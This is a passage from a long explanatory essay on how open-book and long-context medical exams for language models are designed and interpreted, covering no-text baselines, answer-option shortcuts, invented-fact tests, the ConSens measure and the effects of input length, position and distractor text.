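Yang and colleagues also don't report the number of questions, which matters for the narrow gaps. With 1,000 questions, the margin of error on the 2.9-point difference between DeepSeek and PULSE would be about 4 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The margin would be a little over 1 point with 11,200 questions, the size of the CMB test set. The paper reports no error bars or repeated training runs either. The 5.3-point jump in the data-quantity series suggests that a single run can be quite unreliable, since adding 10,000 pairs to 90,000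 should not make that much difference.

The biggest problem for the claim about harm is that the paper does not report how Qwen1.5 scored before any of this training. The published scores are consistent with the 14B model starting at 60%, in which case every mixture improved it and the medical data improved it less, or at 75%, in which case every mixture made it worse.

Some reported details are also inconsistent. Both versions give HuatuoGPT-II's score as 4.37% in the text and 4.73% in the table. The table's figure is almost certainly right, because adding the reported gain of 13.5 points gives the journal's 18.23%. More seriously, the journal version describes the data used in the data-quantity series as purely medical in one place and half general in another. If half was general, the 7B model should have scored close to the 60.42% it got from the equal mixture, but all eight scores are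 lower. The journal's discussion section also describes a method, based on structured medical knowledge bases, that appears nowhere in the experiments.

### What survives

The mixture result is the best supported. The models compared differ only in their training data, so neither size nor starting model can explain the result. If the mixture made no difference, the five scores for a given size would fall in exact order from most to least general data only once in 120 times. They did for both the 7B and 14B models. For the other two sizes, one neighbouring pair is out of order, by 0.35 points or less. All four sizes used the same mixtures, so one unusually poor batch of medical data could have affected them all, but a real trend is more likely.

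The trend's meaning is less certain. Because the same marking rule applied, the models with more general data may have read better or may only have given more answers in the required form. Yang and colleagues could settle this by reporting how many answers they rejected for formatting errors at each mixture.

A model that can't follow an answer format is less useful. If hospital software needs a drug code and the model returns a paragraph, the software may reject the answer or record the wrong thing. A doctor would have understood HuatuoGPT-II's reply about uveitis despite its format. How much a format error matters depends on who or what receives the answer, which is a reason to report format errors separately from wrong answers.

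### Later work on mixing data

The university's page for the journal version lists ten citations. The exam would be difficult to repeat because the 2024 paper doesn't link to the questions or the supplied texts. But the worry behind the study is common among developers, who usually call it "catastrophic forgetting", meaning that a model loses old abilities as it learns new ones. *Doctor Sun* (2025) trained its model on about 300,000 medical examples and then on another 250,000 examples, 80% of which were general. *The Aloe Family recipe for open and specialized healthcare LLMs* also adds general data to prevent forgetting.

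*BioMamba* tests mixing more carefully, on small models that continued their training on research text from the PubMed database. A 370-million-parameter model trained only on PubMed was much worse at predicting Wikipedia text than one that also received general text, and slightly worse even at predicting new PubMed text. Adding general text therefore did not weaken this model in its own field, which is hard to reconcile with the trade-off that Yang and colleagues describe. The proportions mattered, however, and most of the other mixtures tried on a smaller model still weakened it on at least one test. *BioMamba* also measured how much results varied between training runs, and found that some of its apparent gains on a biomedical question-answering test were no larger than that variation.

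## Is the model reading the supplied text or using what it already knows?

A right answer in an open-book exam can come from the supplied text, from stored knowledge or, if the questions are multiple-choice, from clues in the options. In the enoxaparin case, a model could choose "70 mg once a day" only because no other option mentioned a once-daily dose, and it would get the same mark as a model that had read the guideline.

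Testers can check where an answer came from by removing the text, removing only the part that contains the answer, replacing real facts with invented ones, or measuring how much the text changes the answer's probability. Researchers have tried all four methods on medical material, and the results are often harder to interpret than they look.

### Hospital records with and without the notes

The no-text baseline, which Yang and colleagues left out of their Chinese exam, is the simplest control. In *Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering*, AlMannaa, Tseriotou and colleagues (2025) tested four open models from 2024 and 2025 with this baseline. Qwen2.5 7B and the larger Qwen2.5 32B are general models. HuatuoGPT-o1 7B is a medical model built from Qwen2.5 7B, and QwQ 32B is a general model that reasons at length before it answers.

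The questions were about patients in MIMIC, a database of anonymised records from a Boston hospital. The researchers asked the model each question in four settings: with no notes, with the patient's entire history, with only the notes that contained the answer, and with everything except those notes.

One of the four question sets, EHRNoteQA, comes in both multiple-choice and free-text form. Kweon, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *EHRNoteQA*, had GPT-4 draft a question about each of 1,000 patients' discharge summaries, the reports that doctors write when a patient leaves hospital. Three clinicians then removed 38 questions and corrected many of the rest. Every question has one right option and four wrong ones, so chance level is 20%. The models' multiple-choice scores were:

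| Notes supplied | HuatuoGPT-o1 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 32B | QwQ 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.08% | 51.46% | 58.34% | 59.24% |
| All except the relevant ones | 58.35% | 59.86% | 58.72% | 60.15% |
| All | 78.94% | 78.81% | 90.97% | 89.25% |
| Only the relevant ones | 76.87% | 80.90% | 90.33% | 87.57% |

The models got more than half of the questions right with no notes, and 79% to 91% right with the full history. Someone who saw only the second result would greatly overestimate how much the models had learned from the history.

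Since a model with a high baseline has less room to improve, the share of the available improvement is a fairer measure than the plain difference:

share = (score with text − score without text) / (100 − score without text)

Qwen2.5 32B achieved 78% of its possible gain, or (90.97 − 58.34) / (100 − 58.34). HuatuoGPT-o1 achieved 57%, almost the same as the 56% for Qwen2.5 7B, the general model it came from. Qwen2.5 32B gained only about 5 percentage points more than HuatuoGPT-o1 (32.6 against 27.9), so subtraction alone hides most of the difference between them.

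The formula follows from a simple picture of how a model takes the exam. Suppose it finds and uses the right passage for a share r of the questions, and on the others does exactly as well as it would with no text. If b is its score without the text, as a fraction, its score with the text is:

s = r + (1 − r) × b

Solving for r gives the formula above. The formula assumes that a model reads equally well on questions it could have answered without the text and on questions it could not. That is doubtful, because a question that is easy to guess is probably also easy to look up. The share is therefore a rough guide to reading, though a much better one than the raw score.

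### Did the models remember the patients?

AlMannaa and colleagues take the high multiple-choice scores without notes as strong evidence that the models had memorised the notes in training. Models can memorise medical records. The 2025 paper *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* describes training models on data that included more than 13,000 inpatient records, and reports that medical models memorise considerably more than is usual in other fields. But people need credentials to download MIMIC, and apart from the scores, AlMannaa and colleagues have no evidence that any of the four models trained on it.

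Memorised notes would also be difficult to use. Kweon and colleagues give the example question "What was the main problem of the patient?" Even a model that had memorised the whole database could not tell which patient this is without the supplied notes. But some questions mention an admission date, which might be enough to identify someone.

The free-text version of the exam is a better test of the idea. The questions are the same, but the model has to write the answer itself, and a second model grades it for correctness. The average grades, on a scale from 0 to 100, were:

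| Notes supplied | HuatuoGPT-o1 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 32B | QwQ 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.85 | 9.73 | 0.71 | 2.68 |
| All except the relevant ones | 26.62 | 25.24 | 25.59 | 27.46 |
| All | 72.60 | 70.49 | 67.88 | 75.52 |
| Only the relevant ones | 70.73 | 74.44 | 76.01 | 82.03 |

Without notes, every model scored below 10 when it had to write its answers without options. If Qwen2.5 7B knew a share k of the answers and guessed among the five options on the rest, its multiple-choice score would be k + (1 − k) × 20%. Its score of 51.46% gives a k of 39%. A model that knew 39% of the answers should be able to write down many of them, but Qwen2.5 7B could not. Some gap is normal when the options are removed, but this one is very large.

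The answer options probably explain most of it. Some will have helped through ordinary medical knowledge. Another of the example questions asks how doctors treated a patient's breast cellulitis, a skin infection. Even without information about the patient, a model can use stored medical knowledge to infer that the answer is likely to involve antibiotics.

Other options may have been recognisably wrong from the way they were written. GPT-4 drafted the wrong options as well as the questions, and the clinicians had to revise about a quarter of them, for example because they contradicted medical knowledge. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It reached 39% on MMLU, a collection of questions that includes many from human exams, where chance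 is 25%. On MMLU-Pro, for which GPT-4 Turbo wrote extra wrong options, it reached 41%, where chance is 10%. Without the special training, the same model got 23% on MMLU-Pro, so a model doesn't automatically use all the clues in the options.

AlMannaa and colleagues could have separated the two explanations by removing the question as well as the notes, leaving only the answer options. A model that still scored 50% would be relying on clues in the options, whereas a fall to 20% would mean it needed the question.

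### Guessing and declining

AlMannaa and colleagues also conclude that small models memorise more than large ones, because the two 7B models did better on free-text questions without notes. They resampled the questions 5,000 times and found that Qwen2.5 7B's lead over Qwen2.5 32B was very unlikely to be chance, but resampling doesn't show what caused the lead.

A likelier explanation is that the small models guessed and the large ones declined to answer. The grading instructions give the lowest mark both to answers with no correct claims and to failures to answer. A plausible guess is sometimes partly right, so it can score higher than admitting that the model cannot tell without the notes, even though the admission would be far better in a hospital.

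Scores on RadQA, another of the question sets, fit this explanation. Its questions are about radiology reports. Without seeing a report, Qwen2.5 7B scored 39 out of 100. Many scans show nothing alarming, so a guess may do quite well, but Qwen2.5 32B scored less than 4. On a separate measure of how closely the answers resembled the reference answers in meaning, the smaller model scored 71 and the larger scored 10. Even poor medical answers usually score well over 50 on this measure, so Qwen2.5 32B probably gave little or no answer to most of the questions.

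The multiple-choice results suggest the same thing. On these questions a model has to pick an answer, and without the notes the large models scored 7 or 8 points higher than the small ones.

Larger models also tend to know more in general. In *LastingBench*, Fang, Sun and colleagues (2025) removed the text from several sets of long reading questions on general subjects. On HotpotQA, which draws on Wikipedia, GPT-4o still answered 41% of the questions correctly and Qwen2.5 7B answered 26%. Fang and colleagues call this leakage, which implies that the models had seen the test. They may have, but the answers are encyclopedia facts, which a model can learn without seeing the questions.

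If a model declines to answer when it has no text, its baseline score is too low, and the text seems to help more than it does. This may have happened when NotebookLM was given a blank sheet. Testers can avoid this by telling the model to give its best guess when there is no text, and by counting refusals separately from wrong answers.

### Removing only the relevant notes

Removing the whole text takes away the evidence and may also make the model less likely to answer. If the tester removes only the relevant notes, the prompt still looks like a patient's record and contains text the model can use.

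Free-text scores rose sharply when the model was given all of a patient's notes except the relevant ones. Qwen2.5 32B's grade went from 0.71 with no notes to 25.59 with these. AlMannaa and colleagues infer that the rest of a patient's history is informative. This is plausible because hospital notes repeat one another, and an operation described in one note often appears in the medical history of the next.

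But for Qwen2.5 32B, how often it attempted an answer may have mattered more. On the multiple-choice questions, which it had to answer either way, the same extra notes raised its score by only 0.4 points. HuatuoGPT-o1 and Qwen2.5 7B gained 7 or 8 points from them, so the notes contained something useful to those models.

The result therefore depends on the baseline. If the baseline is the score without the relevant notes, HuatuoGPT-o1's share of the available improvement falls from 57% to 49%, while Qwen2.5 32B's stays at 78%. This calculation comes closer to showing whether the model used the notes that contain the answer, which is what most people want to know.

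The control works best when only one document contains the answer. In RadQA, each answer is in a single report, and Qwen2.5 7B scored almost the same with that report removed as it did with no text (38.86 against 39.08). When several documents contain the same fact, the tester has to find and remove all of them.

### When the full record gets in the way

A model can answer wrongly even when the supplied text contains the evidence. On the free-text EHRNoteQA questions, three of the four models scored about 4 to 8 points lower with the entire history than with only the relevant notes, while HuatuoGPT-o1 scored 2 points higher. Most of the models therefore had trouble picking out the relevant information.

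AlMannaa and colleagues also tried retrieval with three of the models on records of more than 8,000 tokens. Their software split the notes into 512-token pieces, found those that best matched the question in wording and meaning, and arranged them by date. The model received only these pieces in one version and the whole notes they came from in the other.

All three models scored higher with retrieval than with the full record on EHR-DS-QA, where a single note usually contains the answer. EHRNoteQA questions often need several notes, and whole notes worked better than pieces of notes. With whole notes, Qwen2.5 7B's multiple-choice score rose from 75.0% to as much as 84.3%. Qwen2.5 32B gained at most 2 points with whole notes and dropped from 89.8% to about 80% with only pieces.

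These comparisons somewhat favour retrieval. For each model, the researchers compared the best result from six retrieval settings, which will look good partly by luck, with a single full-record result.

They also sorted 185 of the EHRNoteQA questions by type with the help of a language model. People judged the model's choices correct in 17 of 20 cases. For each type, the table gives the percentage of questions on which each method did better. The rest were ties.

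| What the question asks about | Questions | Full record better | Retrieval better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of events and changes over time | 41 | 53.7% | 36.6% |
| Specific facts, such as a drug or a test result | 93 | 45.2% | 45.2% |
| Discharge instructions, mental state or overall course | 47 | 27.7% | 61.7% |
| Something missing from the record | 4 | 25.0% | 75.0% |

The full record did better than retrieval on questions about time, which makes sense because listing a patient's operations in order requires finding all of them, and a search can easily miss one. Still, the full record did better on 22 of these questions and worse on 15, a difference that could be chance. Retrieval's lead on discharge instructions and the patient's overall course is more convincing. Only four questions were about missing information, too few to support any conclusion, though after looking through individual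 answers, the researchers thought the full record might even be better for noticing that something is absent.

### An exam about an organ that does not exist

Invented facts rule out stored knowledge more thoroughly, because no model can have learned them. Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025), in *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*, made up an organ called the Glianorex, with its own hormones, diseases and diagnostic tests. A physician wrote an outline, and GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded it into a textbook of about 35,000 words. They then wrote 488 four-option questions from the textbooks and translated them into French.

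The models were not given the textbooks, and nobody could have studied the subject beforehand, so guessing should have produced a score of about 25%. Two physicians who each tried 100 of the questions scored 27%, while the fourteen models averaged 63.8%.

Griot and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3 the options without the questions. It scored 46.5%, compared with 70.1% when it saw both, so the options alone account for almost half of the 45 points by which it beat chance with both. In its reasoning, it sometimes wrote that very specific answers tend to be right in exams, or that one option looked more carefully constructed than the others, and it did not simply pick the longest option.

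The rest came from the questions. In one of them, the patient works night shifts, takes little exercise, eats badly and drinks. The right option includes an exercise plan, giving up alcohol and adjusting his body clock. No other option covers all of these, so a reader can choose it without knowing what a Glianorex is.

Griot and colleagues conclude that multiple-choice exams may reward pattern recognition more than medical understanding. The options-only result supports this, but matching a treatment to a patient's habits is sensible, and a doctor might do the same with an unfamiliar disease. The two physicians said they had resorted to guessing. Language models also wrote all the options and may have left stronger clues than a human examiner would, so models would probably score below 64% on a fictional exam written by people.

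A model can sometimes infer the question from the answer options, so answering correctly without the question doesn't always mean it used a shortcut. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, distinguishes between the two. Models did much better than usual on questions they could also answer from the options alone, but slightly worse than usual on questions the toolkit flagged as having a shortcut. According to *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025), more reasoning doesn't seem to help much when a model sees only the options.

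The results also suggest that some medical training teaches exam technique. Meerkat, a medical model trained entirely on multiple-choice questions, scored 66% and 57% on the two English sets, while Mistral 7B, the general model it is based on, scored 59% and 54%. Meerkat can't have learned anything about the Glianorex, so it had probably become better at taking tests. Its advantage disappeared in French.

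These questions would make a useful open-book exam if the textbook were included in the prompt. Each textbook would take up about 47,000 tokens, well within current context windows, and no model could answer from memory. But the baseline would still be about 64% rather than 25%. Testers could lower it by withholding the answer options, because a model is very unlikely to guess the name of an imaginary hormone. Nananukul and Kejriwal withheld the options from real exam questions.

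### Altered facts and their cost in realism

Changing the facts in a real document takes less work than inventing an organ. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, 2026) started with 203 questions about clinical trials. For each question, the model reads one or more trial reports and decides whether a treatment raised an outcome, lowered it or made no difference, or answers "uncertain". The researchers replaced the treatment's name throughout with that of an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object or a dangerous substance, or with a made-up word such as "blirbex".

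Without the reports, the nine models answered "uncertain" more often about the substitutes than about the real treatments. With the reports, they gave much the same answers about both, even when the substitute was a word like blirbex, which they could know nothing about. This is good evidence that they were using the reports.

They did the same when the reports recommended heroin or mustard gas. Even when the prompt told them to be sceptical, each model's rate of "uncertain" answers about the substitutes rose by less than 13 percentage points on average. HuatuoGPT-o1 was no more sceptical than the others, despite its medical training.

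An open-book exam that alters facts in the supplied text would give full marks to a model that accepts mustard gas as a treatment. A doctor who read the same claim would assume the document contained an error. Making the altered fact more implausible lets the tester be more confident that a matching answer came from the text, but it also makes the exam reward less of the judgement that medicine needs.

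Fang and colleagues found questions that a model could answer without the text, located the sentences that supported each answer, and had a model write several contradictory versions. They kept the version that conflicted most with the model's existing knowledge. In one example, Dubai was replaced with Mars. Scores fell by as much as 30%, but fell less when the researchers substituted a random answer. They attribute the fall to models being less able to rely on recall, but some of it could come from models that read the new sentence and rejected it. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) describes models failing both by ignoring the text and by relying on it too much. MedOdyssey, a set of long medical reading tests, also uses new and counter-intuitive facts to limit recall.

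Invented material has other drawbacks. Clinical reading depends on background knowledge, such as which blood test reflects kidney function, and most of that knowledge doesn't apply to an imaginary organ. The invented text may also contradict itself. The physicians who checked parts of the Glianorex textbooks found small inconsistencies between chapters, including about where the organ is.

In the enoxaparin case, a tester could change the guideline's dose from 1 mg per kilogram to 0.8, and would also have to change every other mention of the dose in the record. For a 70 kg patient, a model that used the page would answer 56 mg, and one that relied on memory would answer 70 mg. But a careful model might point out that the page differs from standard practice, and the tester would have to give credit for that.

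Changing the patient's details avoids most of these problems. If the current weight becomes 76 kg, the right answer becomes 76 mg, and the case stays medically correct. A model can't have memorised the new weight, so the right dose shows that it read the nursing note. To test whether it also read the guideline, the tester still needs the no-text baseline or an altered dose.

### Measuring how far an answer depends on the text

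All these controls compare scores over many questions. ConSens, the measure that Vankov and colleagues proposed, can be applied to a single answer. It compares how predictable the answer is with and without the text.

A language model gives every possible next word a probability. The perplexity of a word is 1 divided by this probability, so a word with a 1 in 100 chance of coming next has a perplexity of 100. Let P_E be the average perplexity of the words in the answer when there is no text, and P_C the average when the text is present. Then:

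ConSens = 2 / (1 + e^(−r)) − 1, where r = log(P_E / P_C)

This simplifies to (P_E − P_C) / (P_E + P_C). The score is close to 1 if the text makes the answer much more likely, 0 if it makes no difference, and negative if it makes the answer less likely.

Vankov and colleagues illustrate the score with the question of what David Baker is known for. The answer is that he is a biochemist and computational biologist. They leave out common words such as "a" and words that already appear in the question, since these are easy to predict with or without the text. This leaves "biochemist", "computational" and "biologist". Adding a sentence about Baker's work on proteins lowers the perplexity of "biochemist" from 4,814 to 264 and that of "computational" from 7,117 to 294. The perplexity of "biologist" barely changes because the word is easy to predict after "computational". The average for the three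 words falls from 3,978 to 186, which gives a score of 0.91. A sentence about a footballer with the same name makes the answer less likely and pushes the score close to −1.

The researchers also tested ConSens on 657 questions about biomedical abstracts. They calculated the score for each question twice, once with the whole abstract and once without the two sentences that the question was about. Removing those sentences lowered the average score from 0.95 to 0.27. A randomly chosen score with the whole abstract was higher than a randomly chosen score without the two sentences about 93% of the time. For a commercial tool that uses a language model as the judge, the figure was 75%. In a further test with three retrieved abstracts, removing the right one lowered the score more than removing either of the others in 89% of cases.

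The average score without the key sentences is still positive, at 0.27. The rest of the abstract is on the same subject and uses the same vocabulary, which makes the answer more likely without containing it. A moderately positive score is therefore weak evidence that a model found what it needed. The scale is also not linear, so a score of 0.8 does not mean twice as much dependence as 0.4.

Another problem with ConSens is that it measures how well the text supports the answer, which is not quite the same as whether the model used the text. Vankov and colleagues calculated the probabilities with Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, and not with the model that wrote the answer. This takes little compute and lets them score answers from models whose probabilities aren't public. But a medical model that learned the enoxaparin rule in training and made no use of the guideline would write the same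 answer as a model that relied on the guideline, and both would get the same score.

A high ConSens score does not mean that the answer is right. If a model recommends 84 mg based on the patient's weight from the admission three years ago, it may well score high because that weight is in the supplied record, even though the dose is wrong.

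## What makes an open-book exam a test of long-context understanding?

A model can rely entirely on the supplied text without having to use a long input. Suppose a tester puts the guideline page, this morning's weight and the kidney result on the last page of the enoxaparin patient's 150-page record, just before the question. A model that ignored the other 149 pages would still get the dose right, so the exam would test only its ability to read a short text.

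What an exam measures depends on the total length of the input, the position of the evidence, the amount of irrelevant text and how closely it resembles the evidence, the number of passages the model has to combine, and whether the text contains the answer. To find out why scores fall, a tester has to change one of these factors and keep the rest fixed. This is hard with real patient records because the factors tend to change together. For example, a longer record usually contains more old measurements of the patient's weight.

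### Length

Fan, Sun and colleagues (2024) describe *MedOdyssey* as the first medical test of long inputs. It has ten datasets, four in English and six in Chinese, with inputs from 4,000 to 200,000 tokens. Some tasks are practical, such as finding the standard term for a medical phrase in a long list or answering questions about a patient's case.

Two of the datasets are "needle in a haystack" tests, in which the tester plants a short fact in a long text and asks about it. The English text consists of clinical guidelines, and the Chinese text comes from the *Compendium of Materia Medica*, a classic work on herbal and other remedies. Fan and colleagues wrote 20 facts for each language, half of them medical and half about a video game. They took the facts from recent sources, including new papers in *The Lancet*, so models were unlikely to have learned them in training. They tested each fact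 in texts of seven lengths and at five positions, from the start of the text to the end.

Moonshot-v1, a Chinese model, answered 82 of 100 English questions correctly at 4,000 tokens and only 22 at 128,000. GPT-4's score dropped from 87 to 78. The facts, questions and relative depths were the same at every length, so the extra text must have lowered the scores. Extra text makes the input longer, but it also puts more distance between the fact and the question and adds material that could distract the model.

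A long input can also stop a model from following instructions. InternLM2 20B, an open model, answered 45 of 100 English questions correctly at 8,000 tokens and none at 16,000 or more. Fan and colleagues required answers in a particular data format, and they blame most of the open models' zeros on failing to produce it after long texts. HuatuoGPT-II lost marks for a similar reason on the Chinese exam, where the inputs were probably short.

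Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these effects in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* by lengthening short problems that models can often solve. They split each problem into evidence and a question, then inserted up to 30,000 tokens of essays between the two. In one task, the evidence was the values of 50 variables and the question was what three of them add up to. The other tasks were school maths, multiple-choice questions from MMLU and programming.

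In a separate run, they asked the model to copy out the evidence and the question word for word, and counted any difference as a failure. They report that accuracy fell by between 13.9% and 85% even when models could retrieve all the evidence. The clearest case is Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU. It copied 97% of the problems perfectly with or without the essays, but its accuracy fell from 63.2% to 39.0% when the essays were added. The 85% figure, from the same model's results on the sums, is less clear-cut. Accuracy there fell from 96% to 11%, but perfect copying also fell, from 100% to 83%, so failure to find the numbers explains some of the drop, but far from all of it.

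Du and colleagues also tried weaker kinds of filler. They replaced the essays with blank space, and then blocked the model from processing the filler at all, which left only a gap. In another version, they put the blank space first, so the evidence stayed right next to the question. The table shows how many percentage points Llama lost with 30,000 tokens of each kind.

| Filler | Sums | School maths | MMLU |
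|---|---|---|---|
| Essays between evidence and question | 85.0 | 12.3 | 24.2 |
| Blank space between them | 48.0 | 7.0 | 20.2 |
| Blocked filler between them | 50.0 | 19.6 | 21.1 |
| Blank space before both | 20.0 | 7.1 | 19.4 |

On MMLU, the loss was about the same regardless of the filler's type or position, which is good evidence that length itself matters. On the sums, the type of filler and the distance both made a large difference. However, no version removed both the distance and the filler. Blocking the filler still left the evidence 30,000 positions from the question, and putting the blank space first still gave the model blank space to process. The effect of "length alone" may therefore combine two different problems, the distance between the evidence and the question and the filler the model has to process.

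Larger models of the time mostly did better. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost 1 point on MMLU, and Gemini 2.0 lost 3.9 but gained 6.2 on school maths. Claude's MMLU score fell from 82.2% to 14.6%, well below the 25% expected by chance, so it may have stopped giving usable answers. The paper lists identical results for Claude on the sums and the programming task, so one of those rows is probably a copying error. Du and colleagues did not run the copying test on these three models, partly because the models sometimes refused to recite the evidence.

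The researchers partly remedied this by asking the model to copy out the relevant text, then giving it only the copy and the question in a new prompt. When the input included 26,250 tokens of essays, this method raised Mistral 7B's school maths score from 35.5% to 66.7%. Testers could use the same method to diagnose why a model fails. If a model answers correctly from its own copy but not from the full record, it can find the evidence, but the long input stops it from using that evidence.

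### Newer models and long inputs

Input length still affects some newer models. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) put a long excerpt from Shakespeare's plays before 400 olympiad maths problems and a set of difficult science questions. The problems were self-contained, so the models needed nothing from the plays.

| Model | Maths alone | Maths after Shakespeare | Science alone | Science after Shakespeare |
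|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 80.3% | 89.6% | 89.6% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 81.6% | 78.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 85.1% | 82.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | 78.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 84.1% | 82.6% |

All five models reason at length before they answer, and all reasoned less when Shakespeare's plays came before the maths problems. Qwen3.5-27B averaged 28,771 reasoning tokens on the problems alone and 16,415 with the plays in front. In a closer analysis of a related model, Qwen3-32B, most of the reduction came after the model had reached its first possible answer, when it would normally check its work.

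To test this directly, Rodionov and colleagues took reasoning that was almost finished, removed the last 64 tokens and had the model continue. With 16,000 tokens of filler in the prompt, the model ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens 46% of the time, compared with 21% without filler. In further tests on two of the models, accuracy fell mainly on the medium and hard problems, so a medical exam of easy look-up questions could miss the effect. A lower score on a long record might also mean that the model found the right weight but checked its calculation less carefully.

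Two other experiments found that length often does no harm. In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026), padding each item in a batch with irrelevant sentences such as "The sky is blue" made little difference to the results. *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) covers four kinds of padding, each placed before or after the material. Length was "not a universal bottleneck", but some models did much worse when the padding was English text. How much a long input lowers scores thus depends on the model, the task and the padding. To measure how much of a low score is due to length, a tester has to give each model a short version of the same exam.

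### Position

A tester measures the effect of position by moving the evidence while keeping the length, the surrounding text and the question the same. If scores drop when the evidence is in a particular place, the model is not using the whole input equally well. Researchers often find that scores drop when the evidence is in the middle, an effect they call "lost in the middle".

MedOdyssey shows that a fact's position in the text can affect one model much more than another. On the English facts, Moonshot-v1 got 91 of 120 questions right when the fact was at the start of the text, 68 when it was halfway through and 77 when it was at the end. GPT-4's results changed little, at 107, 100 and 101. A test with every fact at the start would have made Moonshot-v1 look much closer to GPT-4 than it was.

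The position of evidence is harder to vary in a patient record because the order of the notes carries meaning. If the tester moves this morning's weight to page 3, among notes from three years ago, it may look like an old weight, and a careful reader might rightly hesitate to use it. The tester can instead shuffle whole documents with their dates intact, or leave the record unchanged and measure where the evidence is. Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026) took the second approach in *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records*, for 508 questions about 68 real patients at Stanford. For the median question, the earliest piece of evidence was about 38,000 tokens back from the point where a doctor would ask it. For 63 questions, it was more than 180,000 tokens back.

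Doctors often copy old text into new notes, so Cahoon and colleagues counted only the latest mention of each fact. Otherwise, a diagnosis from ten years ago would seem very distant even if last week's note repeated it. But measuring position is a weaker test than controlling it, because old evidence may differ in kind from recent evidence. A lower score on distant facts would therefore not prove that distance was the cause.

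### Distractor text

Some irrelevant text is harder to ignore than the rest. A model is unlikely to mistake a scene from Shakespeare for a patient's weight, but it could easily get the dose wrong by using the 84 kg recorded for that patient three years ago.

LongHealth, a test based on 20 invented patients, uses distractor text of intermediate difficulty. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) included it in a suite of 30 medical tests run on 61 models. LongHealth has 400 multiple-choice questions, and each patient's documents contain 5,090 to 6,754 words, or roughly 7,000 to 9,000 tokens. In the first task, the model has to find the answer in the patient's own documents. The testers ask each question five times, shuffling the documents each time. In the second task, they mix in documents from other patients.

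The models averaged 82.9% on the first task and 80.2% on the second. Large models reached about 87%, while those with fewer than 7 billion parameters scored between 57% and 70%. Warner and colleagues group LongHealth with "simple long-context" tasks, and the scores support that grouping. The records are also much shorter than the 60,000 tokens in the enoxaparin case.

The gap of 2.7 points suggests that other patients' documents lower scores only slightly. That is not very surprising, since a model may be able to rule out a whole document by the patient's name. The added documents also make the input both longer and more confusing, and separating these effects would require a third version of the task with the same amount of obviously irrelevant text instead. If scores fell only with the other patients' documents, the models would be having trouble telling relevant text from irrelevant text.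 If scores fell equally with both kinds of added text, length would be the likelier cause.

*Evidence-State Rewards for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) describes a way to make much harder distractor text, which its researchers used to train models on general-knowledge questions. A language model writes passages that mention the same people or relationships as the real evidence but lead to a wrong conclusion. The researchers then discard any passage that contains the right answer or makes the question ambiguous.

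The same method would work for the enoxaparin patient. The tester could add several old weights, a kidney result from before the kidneys failed and the dose of a different blood thinner. But checking the resulting test would require medical judgement. For example, a weight from yesterday is arguably good evidence, so a model that used it should not fail.

### Combining evidence from several places

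MedOdyssey's counting tasks require a model to collect several facts from one text. Fan and colleagues took a story about a little star counting penguins and scattered pieces of it through a long medical text. The story is odd, which is meant to keep the model from answering from memory. The model had to list the counts in order. In one version the numbers rise steadily. In the others they repeat, come in no particular order, or include mistakes that the star later corrects.

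GPT-4 got 514 of 600 planted English facts right but solved only 7 of 28 English counting tasks. There was one counting task for each version at each length, and the four longest exceeded GPT-4's context window. Five of its seven successes came from the version with rising numbers, where a model can guess the pattern. In the other versions, GPT-4 solved only 2 of the 18 tasks that fitted in the window. With so few tasks the exact rate is uncertain, but the contrast with the planted facts is too large to be chance.

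A drop like this can mean that the model missed some of the facts, or that it found them all but combined them incorrectly. Newer models are good at combining facts when they don't have to find them first. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested the reasoning of 16 open models on chains of simple logical steps about random symbols, without making them search a long document for the steps. Most could still follow a chain of 128 steps, although one small model dropped to 70%.

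Missed facts add up quickly. If a model finds each fact with probability p, and finding one doesn't affect its chance of finding another, it finds all k facts with probability:

P(all k facts) = p^k

A model that finds single facts 90% of the time would find all three facts in the enoxaparin case (the dosing rule, the current weight and the kidney result) about 73% of the time. This drop can occur even if the model has no particular weakness in combining evidence. A much larger drop would be concerning because it could indicate such a weakness.

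Exam writers also have to check that a question needs evidence from several parts of the record. Hospital notes repeat one another, so a question that seems to require notes from three admissions may be fully answered by the latest discharge summary. *Evidence-State Rewards for Long-Context Reasoning* filters out questions that a model can answer from one piece of evidence, and a medical exam needs the same check.

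### One hundred patients with about thirty admissions each

*MedLoCoMo* (2026) tests whether models can combine evidence across whole medical histories. It covers 100 patients from MIMIC, the Boston hospital database that AlMannaa and colleagues also used. The histories average 74,512 tokens and about 30 hospital admissions, and the longest has 156,528 tokens and 64 admissions.

The models being tested read generated conversations between a doctor and a patient, not the original hospital notes. For each admission, the researchers gave a large Qwen model the discharge notes, radiology reports, diagnoses, procedures and laboratory findings on infections. They instructed it to write a conversation about the hospital stay using only facts from the record. The Qwen model then summarised the conversation, and the researchers gave it that summary when it wrote the next one, so that a long-term illness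 would not disappear between admissions. The conversations, joined in date order, average 1,670 turns per patient.

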